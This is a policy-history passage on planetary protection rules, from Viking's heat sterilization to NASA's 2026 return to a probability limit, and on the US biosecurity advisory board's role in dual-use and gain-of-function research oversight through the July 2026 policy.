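Meltzer recounts that in 1962 L. D. Jaffe, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimated that the best methods could reduce the chance of a microbe surviving on a spacecraft to 1 in 10,000. A NASA conference adopted this as its goal. In 1964 COSPAR used the same figure as the greatest acceptable chance that a lander carried even one living organism. In 1966 it recommended an easier standard, which the United States adopted in 1967. Under it, all missions together should have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planet during its "period of biological exploration",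 the time scientists needed to look for native life. This period was first set at 20 years and later at 50.

COSPAR divided the ceiling among countries. The United States and the Soviet Union could each use 4.4 in 10,000, and all other countries shared the remaining 1.2 in 10,000. NASA then divided the American share among its missions. It first gave each of the two Viking missions to Mars 0.72 in 10,000, but raised their combined share to 2 in 10,000 after the earlier Mariner missions succeeded.

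To check a mission against its share of the allowed contamination risk, analysts multiplied the chance that the spacecraft would reach the surface by the number of microbes aboard, the fraction that would survive the trip and escape from the craft, and the chance that a survivor would grow and spread. The result is the expected number of organisms that grow. When that number is small, it nearly equals the probability of contamination. This simplified example assumes that a tenth of the microbes survive and escape.

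| Spacecraft | Chance of reaching Mars's surface | Microbes aboard | Chance that a survivor grows | Risk of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unheated lander | 1 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 million | 300 in 10,000 |
| Heated lander | 1 | 30 | 1 in 1 million | 0.03 in 10,000 |
| Unheated orbiter | 0.01 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 in 10,000 |
| Unheated lander, lower estimate of growth | 1 | 300,000 | 3 in 1 billion | 0.9 in 10,000 |

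If each Viking mission's share were 1 in 10,000, the unheated lander in the top row would exceed its limit by a factor of 300, while the heated one would easily meet it. The orbiter would also fail unless its controllers chose a path less likely to end in a crash.

Both growth estimates in the table are historical. A 1970 study by the Space Science Board put the chance of growth at 3 in 1 billion, and NASA, in consultation with the board, chose the more cautious 1 in 1 million for Viking. The unheated lander would have narrowly passed under the board's original figure, so in this example the case for heating the spacecraft depends entirely on which of the two expert guesses one accepts.

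### From probabilities to categories and spore counts

Other numbers in the calculation were nearly as uncertain. By one estimate, a capsule like Viking's might have held anywhere from 100,000 to 1 billion microbes. The range was this wide because many microbes were sealed inside components where nobody could sample them. That uncertainty alone changed the heating time by more than 20 hours.

The Viking landers' findings then made it look much less likely that Earth organisms could grow on Mars. Near the surface, the landers found strongly oxidizing chemicals, which destroy organic matter, and detected no organic compounds. The deeper soil seemed too cold for any known Earth organism. The Space Science Board concluded that landers not searching for life could skip the final heating. In 1982 NASA replaced most of the case-by-case calculation with requirements based on the destination and type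 of mission, and COSPAR soon did the same. COSPAR's current policy has five categories.

| Category | Typical missions | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any visit to a body of little interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | No limit on microbes |
| II | Visits to the Moon, Venus or the giant planets | Mostly documentation |
| III | Mars orbiters and flybys | A low chance of hitting Mars, or the limits for landers |
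| IV | Mars landers | Limits on bacterial spores |
| V | Missions that bring material back | Strict containment if the source might harbour life |

Spores are tough, dormant forms of bacteria. To count them, technicians heat a sample to 80°C for 15 minutes and count what grows from the survivors over three days. An ordinary Mars lander may carry up to 300,000 spores on its surfaces, averaging no more than 300 per square metre. A lander that will search for living organisms, or enter a "special region" where Earth microbes might grow, may carry only 30. That figure assumes the lander first meets the ordinary limit and then undergoes a treatment that kills at least 9,999 in every 10,000 organisms.

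Project managers could plan around a spore count much more easily than around a disputed chance of growth. However, the count is a proxy for the microbes on a spacecraft, because many microbes don't form spores or won't grow in the standard test. The spore limits are also still based on the probability method. COSPAR says they evolved from calculations aimed at a 1 in 10,000 chance of suitable growth conditions on Mars.

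### Heating the Viking landers

NASA spent about a decade preparing for the final heat sterilization of the Viking landers. All of the roughly 61,000 parts in each lander had to survive the heat, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested more than 40,000 parts of 262 types. Some solders turned brittle and some capacitors could explode. NASA chose heavy nickel-cadmium batteries because the lighter silver-zinc ones leaked after heating. Workers assembled the landers in clean conditions, sealed each one in a protective shell and baked it at about 112°C for roughly a day. The shell stayed closed until the spacecraft had left Earth's atmosphere.

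The heat treatment also limited the search for life it was meant to protect. Biologists left glucose out of the experiments, although most known organisms can feed on it, because the heat would have broken it down. They also dropped another experiment that needed an enzyme. On one lander, the instrument for detecting organic chemicals developed a leak during the final heating. NASA launched it anyway, because replacing it would have meant sterilizing the lander again and perhaps missing the launch window. The instrument could still do most of what it was designed to do.

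Viking cost about $1 billion, and people in the field often put the share spent on planetary protection at around a tenth. Any such figure is rough, because the tougher parts also made the two landers more reliable. Both worked on Mars for years. Later missions have spent a smaller share. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Ahead of Crewed Missions*, reports that the European Space Agency estimates up to 5 per cent for its Rosalind Franklin rover mission and under 1 per cent for an orbiter.

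### Curiosity's drill bits and the office's move

The Curiosity rover, which NASA launched in November 2011, showed how a project could bypass the agency's planetary protection officer. The sterile drill bits were supposed to stay sealed in a box until the rover reached Mars. Some months before launch, engineers opened the box and mounted one bit in the drill because they worried that a rough landing might damage the mechanism for fitting bits and leave the drill useless. Cassie Conley, the planetary protection officer, learned of the change too late to review it in advance.

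Conley accepted the result because Curiosity was going to Gale Crater, where scientists expected no ice or water near the surface. NASA reclassified the mission as an ordinary lander and barred it from special regions. The engineers may well have made the right choice for the drill, but they took the decision away from the person responsible for it. A few years later, images showed dark streaks on a nearby mountain that might have involved water, and because of the new restriction NASA had to consider how close the rover could go. Scientists now think such streaks are probably dry.

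Until 2017, NASA's planetary protection officer worked in the Science Mission Directorate, which also ran and paid for the missions under review. That year NASA moved the office to its Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, and it then rewrote its policy and technical standards. The main argument for the move was independence, and the 2021 rules describe the officer's job as helping to provide "independent oversight of projects". A safety office has less reason than a science office to favour a particular mission, but it may also have less interest in keeping Mars uncontaminated for future biologists.

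### Tardigrades on the Moon and the gap over private missions

Article VI of the treaty makes governments responsible for what private groups do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of their activities. In the United States, the main checkpoint is the payload review that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) carries out before it licenses a commercial launch. The FAA considers whether launching a payload would endanger public safety, national security or the country's international obligations, and it consults other agencies, including NASA.

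In February 2019 an American rocket launched Beresheet, a Moon lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL. The lander carried a miniature library from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American group that wants to store human knowledge off Earth. The foundation had added several thousand dried tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive for years without water, and had not told the launch authorities. Beresheet crashed on the Moon in April, and that summer the public learned about the tardigrades.

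The tardigrades were very unlikely to do any harm, since they cannot revive without water, and COSPAR's rules for the Moon required documentation rather than sterilization. But the FAA had reviewed the payload without knowing it contained animals. A review that relies on what applicants disclose would also miss undisclosed organisms on a lander bound for Mars, where the consequences could be more serious.

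In 2018 a National Academies committee warned that the FAA, which licenses launches and re-entries, has no clear authority over what a private spacecraft does in between. The committee asked Congress to give a federal agency the power to authorize and supervise private missions that raise contamination concerns. It also urged NASA to write a strategic plan for planetary protection and to restore an independent advisory committee on the subject.

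NASA can fill part of the gap with something close to a funding condition. Its 2021 rules let it give a private mission money, equipment or the use of its deep-space communications if the company makes "reasonable efforts" to follow COSPAR's policy or NASA's own practice. Most companies going to Mars would probably want some of this help. A company that didn't need it would have no such obligation, much like a biotechnology firm without NIH grants in 1976.

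No agency has clear authority to approve a private Mars landing as a whole. The FAA could refuse the launch on the ground that a dirty spacecraft would put the United States in breach of Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, but there is no binding cleanliness standard for private craft to support that argument. The FAA also could not supervise the mission after launch. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorizing space activities that existing rules do not clearly cover, which seem to include private Mars landings.

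### Looser rules for the Moon and Mars

In 2019, NASA also asked an independent board, chaired by the planetary scientist Alan Stern, to review its policy. The board thought some rules were scientifically outdated and needlessly burdened companies. It wanted NASA to move much of the Moon into Category I and to consider treating parts of Mars as Category II. It also proposed separate zones on Mars for human exploration and for the search for life, since astronauts would inevitably bring microbes.

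In July 2020, NASA issued two interim directives, one for the Moon and one for human missions to Mars (NASA, 2020). ExecutiveGov reported that they incorporated recommendations from the 2019 review. The lunar changes were still in place in March 2026, when Benardini, Lalime and Spry of NASA's planetary protection office stated in *Office of Planetary Protection Update* that the period of biological exploration for the Moon is over. Operators need only report certain chemicals that their landers bring or release, so a company could now send tardigrades to the Moon without breaking any biological limit.

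Loosening the lunar rules was reasonable because nothing from Earth can grow on the Moon's surface, and scientists had a good idea of what was there from decades of samples. They have no comparable evidence for most of Mars, especially below the surface.

### NASA's return to a probability limit

In January, *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) already listed the directive on human missions to Mars as cancelled. By March the office was extending its robotic rules to cover crews. The existing limits suit small robots. A spacecraft with an average of 300 spores per square metre reaches the total limit of 300,000 at 1,000 square metres of surface, so a larger one must have a lower average. A human body carries trillions of microbes. The office told the National Academies that the current rules were insufficient for crewed missions and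 for robots with more than 1,500 square metres of surface.

On September 29, 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered the agency to "immediately initiate a return" to a limit of 1 in 10,000 on each mission's chance of contamination (Cowing, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*, 2026). Missions searching for life in their target regions would keep their existing requirements. Isaacman wanted recommendations by December for all the bodies NASA explores. The same day, COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection endorsed a similar option for Mars. A mission could either meet the existing limits or show by modelling that its chance of contamination was no more than 1 in 10,000 over 50 years (Cowing, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*, 2026). The proposal still needed approval from COSPAR's governing Bureau.

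Isaacman argued that the old threshold reflected only what dry-heat sterilization could achieve in the 1960s. Jaffe's reasoning in 1962 supports this. But the directive only partly restores the original rule. COSPAR's 1964 limit applied to the chance that a lander carried any living organism. Isaacman's limit is much easier to meet because it applies to the chance of exposing another world to organisms that could survive and multiply there.

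A limit for each mission also doesn't cap the total risk, as the overall budget of the 1960s did. Ten missions at the maximum risk would use up the old worldwide ceiling of 1 in 1,000, and a hundred would bring the total to about 1 per cent. COSPAR's general guideline still contains the 1 in 1,000 ceiling, but nobody now divides it among countries. This mattered little when governments sent a few spacecraft to Mars each decade, but it would matter much more if companies sent fleets.

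The change also brings back the problem that led NASA to adopt categories, because the answer again depends on estimates of survival and growth. Scientists know far more about Mars than they did in 1970, and NASA has appointed an outside team called M-FORCE to use that knowledge. Its task includes reassessing the chances that microbes escape, survive and grow (Cowing, *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*, 2026). *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) lists eight outside members, including microbiologists, planetary scientists and a law professor. In late October they were due to report to Isaacman within weeks, and NASA planned to publish the findings after approving them. Publication will matter because outsiders can't check a probability limit without seeing the model behind it.

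### Bringing samples back from Mars

Bringing samples back from Mars raises the same problem of back contamination as Apollo did. COSPAR requires that the container never break open on return and that unsterilized material stay sealed until scientists have tested it. If they find anything alive that did not come from Earth, the material has to stay in containment unless they sterilize it. Clean outbound spacecraft also help, because an Earth microbe in a sample could be mistaken for a Martian one and keep the whole collection in containment.

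NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting rock for return to Earth since 2021. The estimated cost of Mars Sample Return, the plan to fetch the rock, grew to as much as $11 billion, and in January 2026 Congress declined to fund the existing programme. It ended because of cost and delay rather than fear of Martian microbes, and the tubes of rock remain on Mars.

China may therefore bring back the first samples. It plans to launch its Tianwen-3 mission around 2028 and return at least 500 grams in about 2031. Chinese scientists have described plans to follow COSPAR's policy and examine the material in a high-containment laboratory, and China has members on the COSPAR panel. But COSPAR reviews a mission only if the government responsible asks it to, and no foreign agency has a right to inspect the Chinese laboratory. The safeguards will therefore depend almost entirely on China, even though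 a leak could affect every country.

### Why the rules have lasted

Planetary protection has lasted largely because many of the people who must follow its rules have their own reasons to do so. A biologist who sends an instrument to look for life needs a clean spacecraft anyway, since microbes from Earth could ruin the result. Tom Young, a former Viking mission director whom Meltzer quotes, thought it "probably didn't hurt" that the scientific and quarantine requirements overlapped. The Apollo engineers had no such incentive to keep lunar dust inside the capsule.

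The rules have also become cheaper to follow as knowledge improved. NASA stopped heat-sterilizing whole landers after Viking and dropped biological limits for the Moon, so most missions avoided the largest expenses. But COSPAR has tightened its guidance where new evidence supported stricter rules. In January 2026 it extended its strictest treatment of icy moons, previously limited to Europa and Enceladus, to all large icy bodies. A mission can avoid this treatment by showing that its spacecraft is very unlikely to reach a place warm enough for Earth life.

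Another, less admirable reason the rules have survived is that the period of biological exploration for Mars runs for 50 years from each launch, so every new mission extends it. Isaacman noted that the original 50 years were nearly over. Nobody has defined what evidence would show that the biological exploration of Mars was complete, so it is hard to say when the protection should end.

This support is weakest among people who go to Mars for other reasons. A company that wants to build a settlement gains little from a clean planet, and contamination would mostly harm scientists. Isaacman's directive keeps the strict requirements for missions that look for life, which have a strong constituency, and loosens them for the rest. But microbes from a dirtier spacecraft that arrived earlier could mislead even a perfectly clean life-search mission. *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft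 on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, 2026) reports a study that found such contamination of later samples unlikely. This finding is reassuring about spores that drift from a lander, but organisms that reached a place where they could grow would be a different problem.

A crewed landing will probably end the present system of spore limits, at least for the areas where people work. COSPAR says its goals "should not be relaxed" for human missions, but accepts that a crew cannot do everything inside closed systems. Rules could then at most keep people and their waste away from the places where Earth organisms might grow. Scientists would need to find those places before the crew arrived.

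## The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the American government on dual-use research, meaning research done for good ends whose results could be misused. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created it in 2004 because officials worried that a scientist might discover how to make a germ more dangerous and publish the method in a journal, where terrorists or a hostile state could find it.

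The board was created only partly in anticipation of harm, because bioterrorism had already happened. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news offices and two senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Nobody has traced this or any other bioterrorist attack to published research. Officials knew that people would use germs as weapons, but they were guessing whether publishing research made such attacks easier.

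Much of the debate later centered on the fear of accidents. SARS escaped from laboratories several times in 2003 and 2004, and the influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. As far as anyone knows, neither virus came from gain-of-function research, which means experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties.

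It is unresolved whether research of this kind caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the literature on the riskiest of these experiments. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that none of the sources identified an illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from them. The auditors also interviewed eight experts. One was convinced "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research had caused the pandemic. The other seven could not name a definite incident, though one thought a laboratory accident was possible. If later evidence proved the first expert right, everything the government has done since 2019 to oversee this research would count as a response to harm, not as a precaution taken before it.

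### The Fink report and the board's charter

Two experiments alarmed biologists around the time of the anthrax letters. Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse plagues altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice, which raised the question of whether someone could do the same with smallpox. In 2002 a team in New York announced that it had built poliovirus from scratch, using published sequence information and DNA ordered from a supplier.

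The National Academies asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to consider what should be done. The committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), made seven recommendations, which Shea (2007) summarizes in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, a Congressional Research Service report. The committee listed seven classes of experiment that might deserve review, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a disease spread, and proposed extending the existing review system for gene splicing to cover them. Scientists and journals would decide for themselves what to publish, and a new national board would guide the system.

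The government created the board long before it created the reviews. HHS chartered it in March 2004, and it first met on June 30, 2005. The charter gave it twelve duties, including developing criteria for identifying dual-use research, recommending a code of conduct for scientists, and advising on national policies for publication. It could give guidance on a particular experiment if the work was a new or unusually complicated type of dual-use research. A university could also ask the board for advice after its own biosafety committee rejected a project.

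The board had no power to stop experiments, inspect laboratories or prevent journals from publishing papers. The government also had few ways to keep basic research secret, because a 1985 presidential directive had made classification the normal means of doing so, and officials rarely classified university biology.

The board was also very small. Its current charter, on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, allows up to 25 voting members. The estimated annual cost is $147,127 plus a fifth of one employee's time, or about $191,000 in total. That is less than half the budget of the committee that succeeded the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

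The board got its first real case within months. Government and university scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and the journal Science was about to publish the work. The HHS secretary asked for the board's opinion. The board unanimously agreed that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse and asked for an accompanying editorial on biosecurity. Science printed the editorial in October 2005. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor, later wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had objected.

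### The bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, investigated whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. Each team altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do.

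The researchers hoped that public health agencies could watch for the same changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines earlier. Critics worried that the altered virus might escape or that someone might use the papers to recreate it and cause harm. Nobody had weighed these benefits and risks in a dual-use review before the work began, because the government did not yet require one. The board learned of the experiments after the teams had written up their results for Science and Nature and Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta.

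In the autumn of 2011, HHS asked the board to review both manuscripts. On December 20, HHS announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never before recommended withholding part of a paper. The editors agreed to wait, on condition that the government find a way to get the full results to scientists and health officials who needed them.

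The government never found a way to share the withheld details only with selected flu researchers around the world. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, and export controls and freedom-of-information law both complicated any restricted list. In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered 22 people in Geneva, mostly flu specialists, who concluded that full publication after a delay would be better than partial publication.

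By then the researchers had voluntarily stopped work. On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. The pause lasted just over a year. Biologists had called for a similar pause in gene splicing in 1974, but they stopped before doing the experiments that worried them most, whereas the flu researchers stopped afterwards.

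The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider the revised papers. Fouchier's new text made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and officials gave the members a classified briefing. They voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June. Before Fouchier could send his final version abroad, the Dutch government made him apply for an export licence, which it granted. Dutch officials therefore had a legal power to block the paper that the American board, which was only advisory, lacked.

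Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota who had voted with the minority, complained to NIH that its staff had arranged the March meeting to produce the result it did. He objected that some of the outside experts who briefed the members did similar experiments and had a stake in the outcome. He also predicted that everyone involved would keep "kicking the can down the road".

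The members had some reason to change their minds. The revised paper described a less frightening virus than early accounts had suggested, and the plan to share details selectively had collapsed. But secrecy was unlikely to work well at that stage, because the editors, the reviewers and many of the teams' colleagues had already seen the findings.

People still disagree about whether the research in the papers was worth doing. Some of GAO's sources valued the papers for identifying the types of mutation that might let H5N1 spread between people, while others pointed out that the papers had not directly produced an approved vaccine or drug. The eight experts split evenly on whether the riskiest gain-of-function work had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses, but seven thought it had advanced scientific knowledge.

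### How the board's advice became policy

The board had proposed a review system years before the flu papers. Its June 2007 framework defined "dual use research of concern" as research that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. It described seven effects that would raise concern about an experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Researchers would screen their own projects, and their institutions would review those that might meet the definition.

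Federal agencies did not turn this into policy for almost five years. The White House issued a dual-use policy on March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second review of the flu papers. It required agencies to search the research they funded for projects that involved one of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and might have one of the seven effects. A further policy, issued on September 24, 2014, required institutions such as universities to conduct the local reviews that the Fink committee had called for about eleven years earlier. It gave them a year to comply (NIH 2014).

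In the summer of 2014, a series of accidents at government laboratories shifted attention from terrorism to safety. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers on NIH's campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. In July, NIH replaced eleven of the board's longest-serving members and told them by email. The board had not held a listed meeting since November 2012.

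That October the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible, and asked the board how to judge them. In its May 2016 report, the board concluded that most gain-of-function research needed no extra oversight. A small subset, which it called "gain-of-function research of concern", might produce a highly virulent pathogen able to spread widely among people. The board wanted officials above the funding agency to review proposals for such research before they were funded.

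The White House published guidance along these lines in January 2017. HHS adopted a review process that December, and NIH ended the funding pause, which had lasted a little over three years.

By early 2023 HHS had put only three projects through this process. Such experiments may be rare, but the funding agency also decided which proposals to refer, and the rule covered only those that it "reasonably anticipated" would create an enhanced pathogen. That year GAO urged HHS to define this standard more clearly, because reviewers might otherwise apply it inconsistently.

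A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, shows how much depended on this judgement. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the group's planned work on bat coronaviruses fell under the funding pause. They accepted its argument that the work did not, but required it to report any hybrid virus that grew much faster than the original. NIH said in 2021 that the group had failed to report such a result promptly, which the group disputed. NIH also said that the viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it. That rules out these experiments as the source of the pandemic, but its origin remains unresolved.

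The government asked the board to review the rules in January 2020, just as the pandemic began, and the members did not meet again until February 2022. Their next report, in March 2023, recommended covering a wider range of pathogens and removing blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules into one policy. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes the policy's two categories, one for dual-use research of concern and the other for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

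| Board's recommendation | Government's response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for dual-use research, June 2007 | Policy for federal agencies, March 2012 | 4 years 9 months |
| Review by institutions, June 2007 | Policy issued September 2014, compulsory a year later | 7 years 3 months, then 1 year |
| Higher-level review of the riskiest proposals, May 2016 | White House guidance, January 2017; HHS process, December 2017 | 8 months; 19 months |
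| Broader, unified rules, March 2023 | Policy issued May 2024, due to take effect May 2025 | 14 months, then 1 year |
| Oversight whatever the source of funds, May 2016 | No general rule by December 2026 | More than 10 years |

The government moved faster in 2016 and 2023 largely because it was waiting for the board's advice. In 2016, for instance, researchers could not resume their experiments until officials decided how to review them. In 2007 no programme was on hold, so agencies lost little by not acting on the board's framework.

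### Conflicts of interest

NIH pays for much of the research in question and also runs the board. Under the charter, NIH's Office of Science Policy provides the staff, and an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting and approves every agenda. The members advise the NIH director as well as the HHS secretary. NIH convened no listed meeting in the two years before October 2014, so the members had little opportunity to press awkward questions during that time.

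Members' conflicts of interest were harder to avoid. People who understand experiments on dangerous viruses often do them, or depend on the same grants as those who do. The charter allows members to recuse themselves, but recusal doesn't remove a general sympathy for one's own field. The board did include specialists in law, security and public health, and the six votes against Fouchier's paper show that its approval was not automatic.

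A worse problem with the HHS review process was that outsiders could not tell who was doing the reviewing. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS publish information about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and had not carried out the recommendation by December 2025. In January 2026 GAO reported that HHS still did not always share key information about its risk reviews. HHS told other federal bodies, but not the public, how many projects involved certain high-risk pathogens and how researchers were reducing the dangers. Secrecy about methods may be necessary in this field, but it is much harder to justify withholding how many projects HHS has reviewed or what kind of experts reviewed them.

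### The 2025 order and the policy of July 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to NIH's *News & Announcements* page. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also halted federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June, NIH told researchers in its *Implementation Update* (2025) how it would terminate or suspend such projects.

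The replacement took more than a year. The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20, 2026, and released it on July 28, almost eleven months after the order's deadline. Until then, the suspensions stayed in place without a permanent rule on which experiments were acceptable.

The new policy bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and that could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it to spread, changing the species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. A scientist could therefore no longer expect federal money to reconstruct the 1918 virus, work that the board had unanimously supported publishing in 2005.

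The ban also covers the creation of mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Nobody has made one, but some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognize it. This is the most clearly anticipatory part of the policy, and it restricts little research at present because few laboratories could attempt the work.

Research that could potentially have one of the seven outcomes is in a separate category. An agency may fund it only after a new national panel has checked that it doesn't cross the line into the prohibited kind. The policy calls this panel an independent third-party review body, and Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, calls it the Independent Third-Party Review Board. An application takes the following route:

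- The lead researcher decides whether the project might qualify and signs a statement to that effect.
- If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps to prepare an analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they also prepare a plan to keep it out of the prohibited category.
- The review board studies these documents and makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days.
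- If the agency funds the work, the local committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

The review board will have access to more information than the older advisory board, which relied on funders to refer cases. Agencies must send it researchers' statements that their projects raise no concern, and it may audit up to a quarter of these each year. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations. But the agencies that fund the research will also set up the board and make the final funding decisions, so it is better described as an advisory body with a right of audit than as a regulator.

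Researchers also face heavier penalties. An institution that breaks the rules could lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Funding contracts must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, so an institution that falsely certifies compliance could face a fraud claim.

Scientists disagree about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control, thinks it could be either too lax or too strict, according to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, considers it an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful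 work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

The complaint about vagueness is well founded. Earlier rules applied to listed agents or to pathogens that could cause a pandemic, while the new one can apply to any biological agent. The same seven outcomes define both the banned category and the reviewable one, so the choice between banning a project and reviewing it may depend on whether its risk counts as "substantial" or merely potential. Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it poorly fits a rule aimed at sudden catastrophe because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

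The review board was due within 90 days of the policy's approval, or by October 18, 2026. No agency appears to have announced the board's creation or members by early December. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the guidance was due on either November 17, 2026, or January 16, 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, showed no such guidance from NIH in late November. Work that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remained paused, and researchers could not get it reviewed because the board did not seem to exist yet.

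### What remains of the advisory board

The new policy does not mention the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Federal law still requires the board to exist, but at the start of September 2026 NIH's page for it listed only five voting members and no meeting since November 2024. The charter on the page was filed on April 7, 2024, and was to expire after two years unless renewed. NIH does not appear to have published a renewal.

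The 2026 policy also removed much of the basis for the board's last assignment. Under the 2024 policy, the government had asked the board to recommend ways to manage the risks from computer models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The new policy largely exempts purely computational research and assigns a group of federal agencies convened by the White House to monitor developments in biology and artificial intelligence. Officials could still ask the board for advice on any subject, but no part of the new system depends on its advice.

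### Research without federal money

The 2026 prohibition is a condition of federal funding. A university that receives federal life-science grants must look for dangerous gain-of-function work in all its laboratories and report any that is privately funded to its main federal funder every year, but it is only "strongly encouraged" to stop that work. Institutions without federal money have no reporting duty. The policy warns that ignoring its standards might hurt their chances of getting grants or contracts later, but a company that never wants either can disregard the warning.

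The select agent regulations do apply to private laboratories, and in November 2021 HHS added some laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to the list of pathogens they cover. But the list cannot cover a pathogen that nobody thought to include, and new research might produce one.

In 2022, for example, researchers at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus and tested the result in mice. The NIH institute that funded some of the team's other work learned of the experiment after it was finished, and an official there said the researchers had not told the institute in advance. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to notify the institute, and that its own biosafety committee and the city's health authorities had approved the work.

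In 2016, the advisory board asked the government to consider overseeing the riskiest research regardless of who funded it. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but nobody had acted on this by December 2025. Trump's order of May 2025 called for a strategy within 180 days on research without federal funding. The policy issued fourteen months later states that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such work and leaves the options to a working group. The government has known about this gap in oversight for at least a decade. The gap matters more here than it did for most gene splicing, because one escaped virus could start a pandemic.

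### Preparing the ground or postponing the decision

The best evidence that the board's early work helped later policymakers is how long its ideas have lasted. The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are almost the same as the seven effects the board described in 2007. Its preferred procedure also survived, in which researchers screen their own work and an institutional committee examines the doubtful cases. When the White House wanted a policy quickly in March 2012, in the middle of the flu dispute, it had the board's definition ready to use. Without it, officials might well have written something worse.

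But the 2026 policy uses the board's list for a different purpose. In 2007 the seven effects served to identify projects that an institution should look at more closely. They now help to define what the government will not fund at all, and the list is probably too broad for a prohibition because it was designed to catch anything worth discussing.

The opposing view is that the board gave officials a respectable way to put off hard choices. They could answer criticism by saying that experts were studying the matter, as they were in 2005, 2015 and 2022. Shea noted in 2007 that without an effective mechanism for handling controversial research, policymakers might create one by law. The board may have made such a law seem less urgent, although there is no direct evidence that it prevented one.

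The dates suggest that the board caused only part of the delay. It took about 24 months from its first meeting to produce the 2007 framework, 19 months to answer the White House's questions in 2016, and 13 months from resuming work in 2022 to publish its next report, or 56 months in total. The government then took 57, 19 and 14 months to issue the corresponding policies, or 90 months in total, and institutions had more time after that to comply with two of them.

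The board also did not prevent the government from acting quickly when it wanted to. The White House paused funding in October 2014 before asking for the board's advice, and issued the 2025 order without waiting for any. The delays were longest when no accident or controversy was forcing a decision, and an advisory committee can do little to create that pressure itself.

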